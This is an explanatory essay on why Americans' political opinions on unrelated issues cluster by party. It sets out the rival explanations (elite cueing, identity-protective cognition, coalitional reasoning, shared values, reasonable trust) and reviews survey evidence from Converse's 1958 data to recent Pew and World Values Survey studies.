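# Group Membership and Political Opinion: Why Partisan Views Cluster and What That Says About Their Reliability

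## Political opinions and the groups people belong to: terms and rival explanations

An American voter who thinks abortion is morally wrong in most circumstances and doubts that the police unfairly target African Americans probably also opposes stricter gun control. The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi gives this example and others like it in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything*. Someone who wants a higher minimum wage and sees no serious problem in illegal immigration, for instance, will probably favor racial preferences in college admissions too. Surveys support these predictions, far more strongly today than in the 1950s.

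It ought to be harder than it is to guess someone's views on policing and gun control from their view on abortion. A view on abortion depends on the moral status of the fetus and on what the state may require of a pregnant woman. A view on policing depends largely on facts about stops, arrests and shootings, and a view on gun control depends on whether the laws save lives and how much weight a right to self-defense deserves. Someone could think carefully about all three and end up with any of the eight possible combinations. Yet two combinations are far more common than the rest, and they match the two big parties. Political scientists have worked on this since at least 1964, when Philip Converse argued in an essay that most Americans did not think in packages of this kind. Philosophers took up the subject later with a different worry, that if party predicts people's opinions, evidence may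 have had little to do with forming them.

### The terms

Clustering is the tendency of opinions on several issues to occur together, so that one opinion predicts the others. Political scientists also call it "constraint" or "issue alignment". Brian Hedden points out in *The Rational Partisan* that opinions can cluster even if most people hold a mixture of liberal and conservative views, so long as the all-liberal and all-conservative packages are each more common than any particular mixture. For example, seven yes-or-no questions allow 128 sets of answers. Suppose a tenth of the population gave the liberal answer every time, a tenth gave the conservative answer every time, and everyone else was spread evenly over the other 126 sets. People with mixed views would outnumber the rest four to one, but the all-liberal and all-conservative sets would each be about sixteen times as common as any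 single mixture.

Clustering would be no puzzle if the issues hung together. Somebody who favors public health insurance will often favor public funding for schools, and for related reasons. The puzzle concerns orthogonal issues, where the right answer to one gives no direct evidence about the right answer to the other. Abortion and the minimum wage are an example. Joshi's test is that a position on one issue doesn't commit a person to any particular position on the other. Hedden finds this too generous, because support for public health insurance doesn't strictly *commit* anyone to public schools either, and those two issues clearly are related. Hedden's repair uses probability. Let *A* and *B* be claims about two issues, and let *E* be all the evidence that bears directly on them, such as the likely effects of an abortion ban. The issues are orthogonal if

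*P*(*A* | *B*, *E*) = *P*(*A* | *E*)

In words: someone who has all the direct evidence and then learns that *B* is true should be exactly as confident in *A* as before. *E* leaves out higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own thinking is, or about who believes what. The exclusion matters. If the same people believe *A* and *B*, then the discovery that they were right about *B* is some reason to trust them on *A*, even though the two subjects have nothing to do with each other. (Hedden has argued elsewhere that evidence doesn't divide neatly into the two kinds, so the formula is an approximation.)

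A party cue is information about which party or leader supports or opposes a policy, such as "Republican leaders back the bill." It does not describe what the policy does. Partisan deference is adopting a belief because people in one's own party hold it. The effect of party cues on people's opinions varies a great deal with the setting. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) reports two large experiments in which information about the policy weakened the effect of the cue, but effortful thinking alone did not.

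A prior belief is what a person already thought before seeing a given piece of evidence. Someone who has read for years that gun bans reduce crime can sensibly doubt, a little, a single study in which crime went up. Two people with different prior beliefs can therefore both read the same table correctly and still disagree afterwards. Their disagreement doesn't establish motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by a wanted conclusion instead of by accuracy. Motivated reasoning is easy to distinguish from the influence of prior beliefs in theory, but quite hard to distinguish in an experiment.

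Partisan sorting is the process by which people's party and issue positions come to match, through a change in either. A Democrat who opposes abortion and becomes a Republican has sorted by changing party. A Republican who gives up on free trade to match the party has sorted by changing position. Cambridge Blog's *How Do Voters Form Their Political Preferences* (2023) describes many Republicans doing this after Donald Trump campaigned against trade deals in 2016. A single survey can't distinguish these two people, since both now hold views that fit their party. To tell them apart, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly or study opinion while a party is changing its position.

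### Explanations that start from the group

Elite cueing is the explanation that citizens take their positions from politicians and commentators on their own side. Its best-known statement is the political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) restates the idea that people respond to a confusingly large number of issues with the positions of the political figures they most trust. On this account, people's views on abortion and taxes can go together even if they see no connection between the two issues, because they follow the same leaders on both.

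The political scientist Gabriel Lenz found a possible sign of cueing in a single poll from the 2012 presidential campaign, described in YouGov's *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*. Among respondents who wanted abortion always legal, 74 percent approved of President Obama's handling of the war in Afghanistan, compared with 14 percent of those who wanted it never legal. Such patterns appeared only among people who knew where the candidates and parties stood on abortion. Cueing would produce this result, but it would also appear if the people who know the parties' positions are those who think most about politics and reason from settled values, a possibility Zaller raises about similar data. Zaller has also conceded that politicians often choose positions by guessing what the public will want, so some of the influence runs from the public to politicians.

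Identity-protective cognition is the explanation that people assess evidence in ways that let them keep the beliefs that mark them as members of their group. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, Kahan, Dawson and colleagues argue that an ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change isn't harmed by the error, because one person's opinion changes neither the climate nor the policy. But openly disagreeing with the people around them can lose them friends, standing and even work. Slanted reasoning therefore serves each individual rather well, but the public suffers when everybody does it. Kahan and colleagues think few issues work this way. Americans don't split over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example, and the explanation applies only where people's answers to a factual question have come to signal which group they belong to.

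Coalitional reasoning is the explanation that people adopt positions and principles that help the groups allied with their own. Pinsof, Sears and Haselton (2024), in *Strange Bedfellows*, call their version Alliance Theory. In this theory, a party is a collection of groups that need each other, and its supporters defend all of them with whatever principle suits the case. A conservative might blame poverty in general on lack of effort, but blame foreign trade when the poor are laid-off factory workers who vote Republican. A liberal might excuse the poor because of their circumstances, but not soldiers who kill civilians by mistake. On this account, there is no point in looking for a principle that unites a package of opinions, because the package reflects who is allied with whom and would be different in another country or decade.

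### Shared values, personality and reasonable trust

One rival explanation is that the issues are related because some deep value or personality trait produces all the opinions in a package. Hedden considers several candidates, but each has trouble explaining the whole package. Conservatives might be united by a preference for small government, but a ban on abortion is a large intrusion into private life. Religion might explain views on abortion and same-sex marriage, but it has little to do with climate change. Concern for the weak fits the liberal positions except on abortion, where conservatives can answer that nobody is weaker than a fetus.

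Moral values may still shape political opinions despite these cases. In *The Full Equation*, a reply to Alliance Theory, Pliskin (2023) argues that people apply their moral values inconsistently in every part of life, and that psychologists don't conclude from this that morality has no influence. People may also choose allies who already share their beliefs, in which case the values came first. In *Distinguishing between Worldview Conflict and Shared Alliances*, Brandt and Cassario draw competing causal diagrams, one in which similar values lead people into an alliance and another in which people form the alliance and then adopt values that justify it. Much of the existing data fits both, which makes it hard to tell which is right.

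The personality version often includes the further claim that conservatives think less reflectively than liberals or distort evidence more. Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, tested that claim and got results inconsistent with it.

Another reply is that people do follow their group, and that nothing is wrong with this. Nobody has time to research every policy. A person who has thought hard about abortion, and has found some people sensible on the subject, has a reason to listen to them about guns, particularly where the answer depends partly on values they share. Rini (2017), in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology*, argues that favoring the testimony of fellow partisans is not always an intellectual vice. If so, sensible people with limited time would produce some clustering. The same behavior can be described as reasonable trust or as elite cueing,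 depending on whether the follower has a good reason for it.

### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations may be true of the same voter, but they predict different things in four situations. The entries below use the simple form of each explanation, and some are predictions inferred from its logic that its defenders haven't published.

| Explanation | A leader changes position | Skilled reasoners see unwelcome data | Alliances differ between countries | People earn money for accuracy |
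|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite cueing | Followers change too | Skill matters less than knowing the party line | Packages match what local leaders combine | Little change: people believe what they heard |
| Identity-protective cognition | Followers change once the new view marks the group | Skilled people on opposite sides end up further apart | An issue divides people only where it is a badge | Party gaps shrink: errors now cost something |
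| Coalitional reasoning | Followers change unless the new view hurts an ally | Skill goes into defending allies | Packages match which groups share a party | Gaps shrink where answers were a show of support |
| Shared values or personality | Followers keep their view or desert the leader | Skilled people agree on facts and differ on aims | Similar values produce similar packages | Little change |
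| Reasonable trust | Followers change most where they know least | Skilled people read the data correctly, though they may doubt it | Packages match whom people trust locally | Little change: people were already trying to be accurate |

If a follower changes position when the leader does, that is evidence against the shared-values explanation, but it is consistent with nearly every other explanation in that column. It helps to know how much the follower understood about the policy, and whether the leader prompted the change or was responding to a shift already under way among supporters.

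Kahan and colleagues' most distinctive prediction is that the two sides of a public conflict over science should move further apart as their skill with numbers rises. Identity-protective cognition implies this because more skilled people are better at explaining away what they don't like. A more familiar view blames such conflict on poor understanding, which implies that the two sides should converge as skill rises. Prior beliefs complicate the test, since a skilled person may have read more and so have a firmer starting view.

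Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret than they appear in the table. Pliskin objects that the evidence for Alliance Theory comes entirely from the United States, where two parties must each hold together a very broad coalition. In a parliament with many small parties, voters and politicians have less need to compromise with unlikely allies, so Pliskin expects their moral values to be easier to see. Someone who explains packages of opinions by shared values can therefore accept that the packages vary from place to place, as long as the variation depends on how much pressure there is to form alliances.

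Expressive responding means giving a survey answer that shows support for one's side instead of the answer one believes. If paying respondents a dollar for each correct answer shrinks the gap between the parties, some of them may have known the truth all along and answered to support their side. Others may have believed their party's version until the money gave them a reason to think again. Identity-protective cognition can't explain the first group's answers, because they never held the false belief. Payment also doesn't help with a question such as whether abortion is wrong, because researchers can't say which answer is correct.

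### What caused a belief, and whether it is true

Even if one of these explanations were completely correct, it would not settle whether the voter at the start is right about guns. Arguments about partisanship often confuse what caused a belief with whether it is true or whether the person is justified in holding it. A child who believes that the earth is round because a teacher said so has a true belief with a social cause, and the belief is justified because teachers are reliable about this. A gambler's hunch can be true without being justified, and a careful jury can reach a justified verdict that is false because the witnesses lied.

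Party influence also affects both sides, so we can't tell from it alone which side is wrong. Even if every Democrat and every Republican took their view of the minimum wage from their leaders, a higher minimum wage would still either reduce poverty or not, and one party's followers would be right about that.

The cause of a belief matters to its justification because some causes are more reliable than others. One test of a source's reliability is whether it would have produced the same belief whatever the truth was. A voter who would hold the opposite view of guns had their parents voted the other way has some reason to be uneasy, though not yet a reason to switch sides. Joshi grants that a person may rely on a party that is in fact reliable, provided the person has adequate access to that fact, but argues that partisans on both sides should still moderate their views. Hedden responds with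 a model in which belonging to a cluster should raise one's confidence. Both assume for the sake of argument that the issues are orthogonal. They disagree about how the clusters arose, and in particular whether the two clusters must have arisen in the same way.

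## American opinions on unrelated issues, from the 1950s to now

In 1958, candidates for Congress and a national sample of the electorate answered nearly the same questions on seven subjects, including federal help with jobs, aid to schools, fair treatment for Black workers and economic aid abroad. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used the answers to test whether ordinary people's opinions were as closely related to one another as politicians' were. For each pair of questions, Converse calculated a coefficient, which is 0 when one answer gives no help in guessing the other and 1 or −1 when the two always go together. The averages below ignore the coefficients' signs.

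| Average strength of the link | Candidates for Congress | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Even the candidates' lowest average, 0.25, is higher than the public's highest. Some of the public's opinions were also linked in ways a newspaper reader of the time would not have expected. Candidates who favored federal aid to education tended to favor an active American role abroad (0.35), but among the public the link was weak and reversed (−0.17). One man in the sample called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for workers against the rich, but he also felt strongly that private business should run things like housing and electric power.

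Converse found one pair of opinions that the public linked more tightly than the candidates did. Views on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing correlated at 0.57 among the public and 0.31 among candidates. Converse thought this was because both questions depended on how people felt about a group they could easily picture. Most other combinations of opinions have to be learned. A few politicians and thinkers put them together, and everyone else picks up "what goes with what", usually without the reasons. Someone who had never heard that support for school aid goes with support for foreign aid would have no reason to connect them.

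### Thirteen people out of twenty

Low correlations between opinions on different issues might only mean that each voter combined them in a way that made sense to that voter alone. If so, each voter's opinions should at least have been stable over time. Converse tested this using repeated interviews of the same people, roughly two years apart. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Nobody had repeatedly interviewed members of Congress, so Converse guessed from their voting records that their figure would be 90%.

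Over three interviews, people's first answers predicted their third about as well as their second answers did. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the second answers should have predicted better. Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest have none and answer at random. This would explain the result, because neither fixed opinions nor random answers change gradually over time. On this model, if thirteen people in twenty gave the same answer in two interviews, about 30 percent would have a settled view, because all of them would match and so, by chance, would half of the other 70 percent.

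Converse's model fitted almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and power. He concluded that less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small number of people who really were changing their minds. He concluded more generally that "large portions of an electorate do not have meaningful beliefs" even on issues that politicians have fought over for years. Coppock and Green (2022) still place his essay at the forefront of public opinion research.

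### Were the questions to blame?

People may have had real opinions that the surveys measured badly. Someone who consistently wants public housing only for the elderly may agree with a vague statement about housing one year and disagree two years later. Hare, Highton and Jones (2021) trace this argument in *The Space of American Public Opinion* through several decades of work, from Achen in 1975 to Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder in 2008.

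Random error in the answers always pulls a correlation toward zero. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of question 1 × reliability of question 2)

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from people's actual attitudes. Suppose two attitudes really correlate at 0.6, but each question has a reliability of only 0.4. The survey will show a correlation of 0.24, about what Converse found. Averaging helps, because random errors on different questions tend to cancel. If the survey asks five such questions on each subject and averages them, reliability rises to about 0.77 and the observed correlation to 0.46. Real surveys behave this way too: Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, confirmed that opinions in different policy areas look more closely connected when researchers average several questions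 in each.

The error account also explains the odd result over three interviews. If people have a fixed attitude but report it with new random error each time, their first answer will predict their third as well as their second does. The result is therefore consistent with both accounts.

Converse had anticipated the objection that bad question wording made answers unsteady, and he looked at people who had brought up a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard questions on that subject were much steadier, nearly as steady as people's party loyalties. If the wording were simply bad, their answers should have been unsteady too. This is a fair reply but not a conclusive one, since people who care about a subject may also find it easier to understand a badly worded question.

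High correlations between averages don't refute Converse either. If one person in five were a consistent liberal or a consistent conservative and the rest answered every question by tossing a coin, the answers to any two questions would correlate at 0.2. But the average of ten answers on economics would correlate with the average of ten on morality at about 0.71, even though four-fifths of the people had no opinions, because the random answers largely cancel out.

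A more informative test compares well-informed and poorly informed people after averaging their answers to several questions. Hare and colleagues did this using the 2012 American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, with a four-question scale of traditional moral values and a six-question scale of belief in equality. The two scales correlated at 0.14 among the people who knew least about politics, 0.32 in the middle group and 0.60 among those who knew most. Some of this gap could be an artifact, because poorly informed people may answer with more error as well as less conviction. Still, survey error probably explains much of Converse's low figures but not the whole difference between people who follow politics and people who don't.

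### Sorting without much clustering, 1972 to 2004

Baldassarri and Gelman analyzed 47 questions from the National Election Studies. Few of the questions were asked throughout the period, so they tracked each correlation over the years for which it could be calculated, then estimated the average trend. The typical correlation between an issue and party identification, about 0.17, rose by 0.05 a decade, while the typical correlation between two issues, about 0.15, rose by only 0.02. Correlations between party identification and moral issues such as abortion rose fastest, by 0.08 a decade, from almost zero in the 1970s.

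Opinions can line up with party without lining up with each other. Suppose that views on abortion and taxes are unrelated, and that everyone inherits their parents' party regardless of their own views, so neither issue is correlated with party. Now suppose people choose for themselves. Those who agree with one party on both issues join it, and those with mixed views pick a party by coin toss. Three-quarters of the people on each side of each issue now belong to the matching party, so each issue's correlation with party has risen from 0 to 0.5. Nobody has changed their mind on either issue, and views on abortion still don't help predict views on taxes.

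Baldassarri and Gelman thought the parties had moved apart, which made it easier for voters to find the one that matched their views. Survey error probably exaggerates somewhat how much more issues have become correlated with party than with each other. A correlation between two issues involves two noisy answers, but a correlation between an issue and party involves only one, because people report their party very consistently. A true rise of the same size in both correlations would therefore look smaller between issues.

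The averages also combine different trends among rich and poor. In the wealthiest third of the population, views on civil rights and moral issues became more closely linked to party and to each other over these three decades. Among the poorest third, these links strengthened little or not at all on civil rights and only moderately on moral issues. Throughout the period, people interested in politics had more closely linked opinions than other people.

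### The rise after 2004

The sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy added the election surveys of 2008, 2012 and 2016. Kozlowski described the results in an interview with Grossmann (2019), in *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication*, a political science podcast. People's opinions came to match their party even faster than before, and this time their opinions on different issues also became more correlated with each other. The correlations between issues were flat or slightly lower in 2008, and the largest jump came in 2012, before Donald Trump ran for president as a Republican. Moral issues had led the earlier changes, but economic and civil rights issues led those after 2004. Kozlowski and Murphy compared each question with itself over time, so the rise isn't due to newer surveys asking more divisive questions.

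The rise also occurred among people without a college education and people with little interest in politics. Converse would not have expected this, because he thought a package of opinions spreads only as far as information about it. Kozlowski suggested that online media and cable news might have contributed.

Martin Wattenberg, a political scientist whom Grossmann interviewed for the same episode, reread the answers Americans give in their own words when asked what they like and dislike about the parties. Converse had put only about 15 percent of 1956 voters in the top groups, those who relied on a broad yardstick such as liberal versus conservative or mentioned one in passing. Wattenberg put almost half of recent voters in the top groups, but he included a new category for people who discuss many specific policies without using ideological terms. The share grew about as much as expected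 from rising education until 2000, and faster after that.

More recent work mostly agrees that opinions have grown more connected. Abramowitz's *Peak Polarization?* finds that a single liberal–conservative dimension largely explains ordinary Americans' policy preferences in the 2020 election study. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes research by Ojer and colleagues in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans on key issues widened over thirty years, even as views within each party became more varied, especially among Democrats after 2010. That variation is hard to explain by sorting alone, which should make each party more uniform.

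The way people describe their politics can also make their opinions look more connected than they are. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) asked Americans where they stood from left to right, overall and on particular issues, and whether they agreed with specific policies. Overall self-placement accounted for over 61 percent of the variation in a left–right score built from the policy answers. But on global trade and the regulation of corporations, self-described conservatives and liberals placed themselves on opposite sides even though they broadly agreed with the same liberal policies. On those issues, a survey that relied on the labels would have found much more clustering than one that asked about policies. According to *Bayesian Polarization* (2025), it is still debated whether the public has changed its beliefs or only brought its views into line with its party identity.

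### What a correlation of 0.4 can predict

Joshi reports a small dataset that illustrates numbers of this size. Cullen, who collected it, asked 406 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, how far they agreed with nine claims about abortion, carbon taxes, illegal immigration, same-sex marriage, the minimum wage, gun control, racial preferences in college admissions, policing and business regulation. Respondents also placed themselves on a seven-point scale of political identification, which came near the end so that it wouldn't prompt them to answer as partisans.

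Political identification correlated with all nine answers, at between about 0.48 and 0.58, ignoring sign. Answers on different issues also correlated with each other, at 0.44 for the minimum wage and policing, 0.38 for carbon taxes and same-sex marriage, and −0.39 for illegal immigration and gun control. The last figure is negative because people who worried about immigration tended to oppose gun control. The strongest correlation between two issues was −0.54, for abortion and same-sex marriage.

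Joshi compares these figures to the correlation between height and weight among male college students, which is also about 0.4. Knowing that a student is tall improves a guess at his weight, but plenty of tall students are thin. Suppose that two yes-or-no questions each split a hundred people evenly. Guessing everyone's second answer from their first gets 50 right if the correlation is 0, and 70 right and 30 wrong if it is 0.4. At that rate, someone who guesses five more opinions from one will usually get at least one wrong.

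For opinions measured on a scale, researchers usually square the correlation to find how much of the variation in one opinion the other accounts for. At a correlation of 0.4, that is 16 percent. Group averages are far easier to predict than individual opinions. A pollster who compares a thousand supporters of gun control with a thousand opponents can be practically certain which group will worry more about illegal immigration. Most commentary about "what liberals think" relies on this kind of group prediction, which can easily lead people to make overconfident guesses about individuals.

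Cullen's answers were also analyzed using principal component analysis, which combines each person's answers into one score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between people as possible. If the nine answers had been unrelated, the best single score would have captured about a ninth of the variation, or 11 percent. It captured 44.2 percent, and the analysis found no second component. The other 55.8 percent is a mixture of real departures from the left–right pattern and ordinary survey error, which the analysis can't separate.

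Comparing Cullen's 0.4 with Converse's 0.11 does not show how much clustering has grown since 1958, because the coefficients are of different kinds and Cullen's 406 paid internet users are not a national sample. Cullen's nine claims were also chosen because the two political camps disagree about them. A list that included trade policy would have given weaker results.

### Who clusters, and how many people don't

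Baldassarri and Gelman found that only 6 percent of people surveyed in 2004 were Republicans who called themselves conservative, opposed abortion at least in part, and took conservative positions on both affirmative action and health insurance. About 85 percent of Republicans missed at least one of these four criteria, and almost 90 percent of Democrats missed at least one of the liberal equivalents. These figures probably overstate how mixed people's views were, because four criteria are fairly demanding and one careless answer can make a consistent person look mixed.

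The most recent large count comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,357 adults in November 2025 and sorted them into nine groups by their answers to thirty questions about political and social values, without using party. Two strongly conservative groups make up 21 percent of the public, two strongly liberal groups make up 17 percent, and five groups with more mixed values make up the remaining 62 percent. About 15 percent of Republicans, including those who lean Republican, fall in a group left of center, and a similar share of Democrats fall in a group right of center.

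The largest group, which Pew calls Order and Opportunity Left, makes up 18 percent of the public. Its members are liberal on economics but worry more about crime, and support more restrictions on immigration, than other mostly Democratic groups do. On the right, 83 percent of the group called Faith First Conservatives want abortion illegal in all or most cases, compared with 43 percent of the Unconventional Right, a younger and less engaged group that also leans clearly Republican. The number of groups, nine, deserves little weight because Pew used cluster analysis, which will divide people into groups even if their views vary gradually. The method groups people who gave similar answers and doesn't test whether opinions cluster.

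Pew's four consistent groups vote more than the others, follow politics more closely and talk about it more. Converse similarly estimated, from interviews about the 1960 campaign, that the most politically sophisticated 6 percent of the electorate made up over 15 percent of the audience at a typical rally. Anyone who judges the public by the people who argue about politics will therefore overestimate how many people agree with one side on everything. Opinions can cluster strongly even when most people hold a mix of views from both sides, as the arithmetic of the seven yes-or-no questions showed earlier. Growing clustering also doesn't show that the political center has emptied, a common claim that Fiorina (2024) questions, because opinion on each issue could stay as moderate as before while the issues became more closely linked.

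This pattern, like the 2012 poll on abortion and Afghanistan, fits both elite cueing and the idea that engaged people reason more from settled values.

### One dimension or two

Cullen's data have one underlying dimension, but Joshi also describes research that finds two. Weeden and Kurzban (2016) argue that opinions on race and immigration correlate with opinions on economics, while opinions on abortion, marijuana and homosexuality form a separate "religious" dimension. Across the whole population the two dimensions are only weakly correlated, so someone who wants higher government spending may well oppose abortion. But among white Americans in the top fifth for "human capital", roughly education and skills, the two have long been moderately correlated and have recently become much more so, and a single left–right dimension describes this group's opinions fairly well.

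Averaging people's answers across issues can hide their disagreements, as the political scientist David Broockman had pointed out. If one person takes the most liberal position possible on guns and the most conservative possible on health spending, and another does the reverse, their averages make them look like identical moderates even though they disagree on both issues. To avoid this problem, Hare and colleagues added up how far each pair of respondents disagreed on each question, then placed people on a map so that the distances between them matched their disagreements as closely as possible. The same method can rebuild a map of a country from a table of driving distances. The question is how many dimensions the map of opinions needs.

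In each of three surveys, with 80, 12 and 58 policy questions, two or three dimensions were enough to describe people's answers, and adding more barely improved the fit. The first dimension separated Obama voters from Romney voters and Clinton voters from Trump voters, and the second added very little to predictions of the vote. The pattern was clearest among people who knew the most about politics, but even the answers of the least knowledgeable fitted better than a scrambled version of the same data, so those answers weren't purely random.

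Hare and colleagues conclude that economic and cultural views are still distinct but now so closely linked that one left–right score approximates both well. Like Weeden and Kurzban, they find that a single score works best for people who are better educated or better informed. The two teams disagree mainly about how well it works for everyone else. Whether a single score is enough also depends on its purpose, since it may be enough to predict votes but not to describe what people want.

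The number of dimensions matters less to the puzzle about unrelated issues than one might expect. Joshi points out that immigration, the minimum wage and affirmative action all fall within Weeden and Kurzban's racial and economic dimension, yet still seem unrelated to one another.

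## The same issues in ninety-nine countries

An old theory in psychology would explain why a single left–right score fits many Americans fairly well. In *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), Theodor Adorno and three colleagues argued that a person's political, economic and social convictions often form a coherent pattern that expresses deep traits of character. The psychologist John Jost and colleagues gave the idea its modern form in 2003. They argued that people who most need security and certainty favor traditional rules about sex and family because the rules are familiar, and oppose redistributing wealth because that would upset the existing order. Cultural conservatism (on subjects such as abortion and immigration) and economic conservatism (a preference for free markets and little redistribution) would then have the same cause. Psychologists call this theory the "rigidity of the right".

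If the psychological theory describes people in general, the two kinds of conservatism should go together in Nigeria and Poland as well as in Ohio, even among people who rarely think about politics. Converse's account implies that they should do so only where politicians have combined them, and mainly among people who pay attention. It is hard to test these views against each other with American data, but most of the evidence for the psychological theory is American. *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020) notes that about three quarters of the data in a recent meta-analysis of fear and right-wing belief came from the United States, and only about 4 percent from outside Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand.

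### Six pairs of opinions

Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) ran a much broader test in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, using the World Values Survey, which asks national samples around the world the same questions. Their data came from 229 samples in 99 nations, with 325,802 people interviewed between 1989 and 2014. Each of the world's ten most populous countries appears at least twice.

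Malka and colleagues measured three cultural opinions and two economic ones. The cultural opinions were on sexual morality, immigration and gender roles. The sexual morality score averaged people's ratings of abortion and homosexuality, each from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). People also chose among four policies toward foreign workers, from letting in anyone who wants to come to prohibiting them all, and said whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. The economic opinions were on social welfare and business ownership. The social welfare score averaged two ten-point scales, one on whether incomes should be more equal and one on whether the government should do more to provide for people. A single ten-point scale covered private versus government ownership of business.

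Pairing each of the three cultural opinions with each of the two economic ones gives six pairs. A higher score always meant a more right-wing answer, so the rigidity theory predicts positive correlations.

| Cultural opinion | Economic opinion | Average correlation | Nations significantly positive | Nations significantly negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual morality | Social welfare | −0.027 | 15.3% | 37.8% |
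| Sexual morality | Business ownership | −0.023 | 20.8% | 35.4% |
| Immigration | Social welfare | −0.046 | 11.1% | 46.9% |
| Immigration | Business ownership | −0.058 | 7.4% | 58.0% |
| Women's role | Social welfare | −0.013 | 12.2% | 36.7% |
| Women's role | Business ownership | −0.023 | 8.2% | 34.0% |

For every pair of cultural and economic views, cultural conservatives leaned left on economics in more countries than they leaned right. Between 35 and 58 percent of countries, depending on the pair, showed no clear link.

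These correlations are tiny, however. A correlation counts as "significant" if chance would produce one that large less than one time in twenty when there is no real link, and with about 3,300 people per nation, roughly 0.035 is enough. If people used one answer to guess another on evenly split yes-or-no questions, the strongest average in the table, −0.058, would let them guess right about 53 times in a hundred, compared with 50 by chance and 70 at Joshi's correlation of 0.4.

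When Malka and colleagues compared people of the same sex, age, education and income, opposition to immigration still went with left-wing views on both economic measures. Conservative views on sexual morality and women's role went with support for government ownership but had no detectable link to views on welfare. Worldwide, none of these conservative cultural views had a significant link to right-wing views on either economic measure.

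### Protection and freedom

A need for security could easily lead someone to support the welfare state, because unemployment pay and state pensions protect people from sudden losses and free markets don't. Malka and Soto (2015), in *Rigidity of the Economic Right?*, argue that people who crave stability will naturally want the government to protect both their way of life and their income, unless something pushes them the other way. People who crave it less will be happier for the government to leave both alone. Malka and colleagues call this a contrast between protection and freedom, and it is roughly at right angles to the familiar contrast between left and right.

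The World Values Survey allowed a direct check in its 2005–07 and 2010–14 rounds, which asked people how closely they resembled certain descriptions. People scored high on the need for security and certainty if they identified with a person who valued secure surroundings, proper behavior and tradition, and low if they identified with a person who loved adventure. In both rounds, people who scored higher tended to give more conservative answers to every cultural question and more left-wing answers to both economic ones.

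People with more education or income were more liberal on culture but more right-wing on economics, even after the analysis accounted for their need for security. A poor and anxious voter would therefore have two reasons to want both cultural and economic protection.

So personality may still matter in politics. The need for security predicted cultural opinions much as Adorno and Jost would expect, but it predicted economic opinions in the opposite direction from what their theory predicts. This is also a small problem for the view that opinions have no natural organization, which predicts correlations of zero rather than slightly negative ones.

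Political views also seem to vary with the kind of insecurity people feel. Brandt and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries to compare six types of threat. People who worried about economic threats tended to hold more left-wing economic views, and people who worried about violence tended to hold more right-wing cultural views. There were exceptions, and the links varied between countries. The researchers tested 26 characteristics of countries, from inequality to climate, but few could explain the variation.

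Voters who want both kinds of protection may have trouble finding a party. Malka and colleagues cite research on Western Europe, where many people hold traditional cultural views and left-wing economic views but parties have tended not to offer both. They suggest that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign appealed to similar voters by combining nationalism with promises to leave Social Security and Medicare alone.

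### Countries with a communist past

The negative correlations were concentrated in formerly communist countries. Each of the six correlations was significantly negative in most of these countries, from 51.9 percent of them for women's role and welfare to 84.0 percent for immigration and business ownership. None was significantly positive in more than 7.4 percent.

Elsewhere the results were more mixed. Conservative views on sexual morality went with support for private ownership in 27.5 percent of the other nations and with support for government ownership in 23.2 percent, and the average correlation was −0.001. Views on immigration and women's role still tilted toward the protection pattern. The correlation between immigration and business ownership, for example, was significantly negative in 46.4 percent of nations and significantly positive in 10.7 percent. So the claim that cultural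 conservatives usually lean left on economics depends partly on how many post-communist nations are in the sample, but even without those nations, they don't usually lean right.

A defender of the rigidity theory could reasonably reply that if anxious people cling to what is familiar, then those in Poland or Russia should cling to the state-run economy they grew up with. This reply preserves the link between insecurity and resistance to change. But it makes the opinions in the package depend on a country's history, so the theory no longer explains why cultural conservatives in particular should want free markets. The theory also doesn't explain why the average correlations outside the post-communist world were close to zero instead of positive.

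### Who holds the familiar package

Malka and colleagues found the left–right package mainly among people who were interested in politics and lived in developed countries. They measured engagement by asking how interested people were in politics and how important it was in their lives, and development with the United Nations index that combines income, education and life expectancy. For all six pairs, engagement aligned cultural with economic conservatism more strongly in developed nations than in less developed ones, and the difference was significant for four. Even among engaged citizens of developed nations, the link ranged from zero to slightly positive. The results were similar when they compared nations with liberal attitudes to sex to nations with traditional ones.

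Malka and Soto explain this with the idea of a menu: politicians and journalists in many countries present opinions in bundles, in which "conservative" means both traditional values and low taxes. Someone drawn to traditional values who follows politics comes to identify as conservative, learns that conservatives oppose redistribution, and moves to the right on economics to match. Someone with the same temperament who ignores politics doesn't learn this and goes on favoring generous pensions. An experiment by Johnston and Wronski, which Malka and Soto describe, supports this. Americans with a strong need for security favored right-wing cultural policies whether or not they saw which side backed them, but they were much more likely to favor right-wing economic policies when told that these were Republican positions.

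This is elite cueing with a psychological starting point. Proponents of Alliance Theory could accept most of it and add that the combination of positions on offer reflects which groups share a party.

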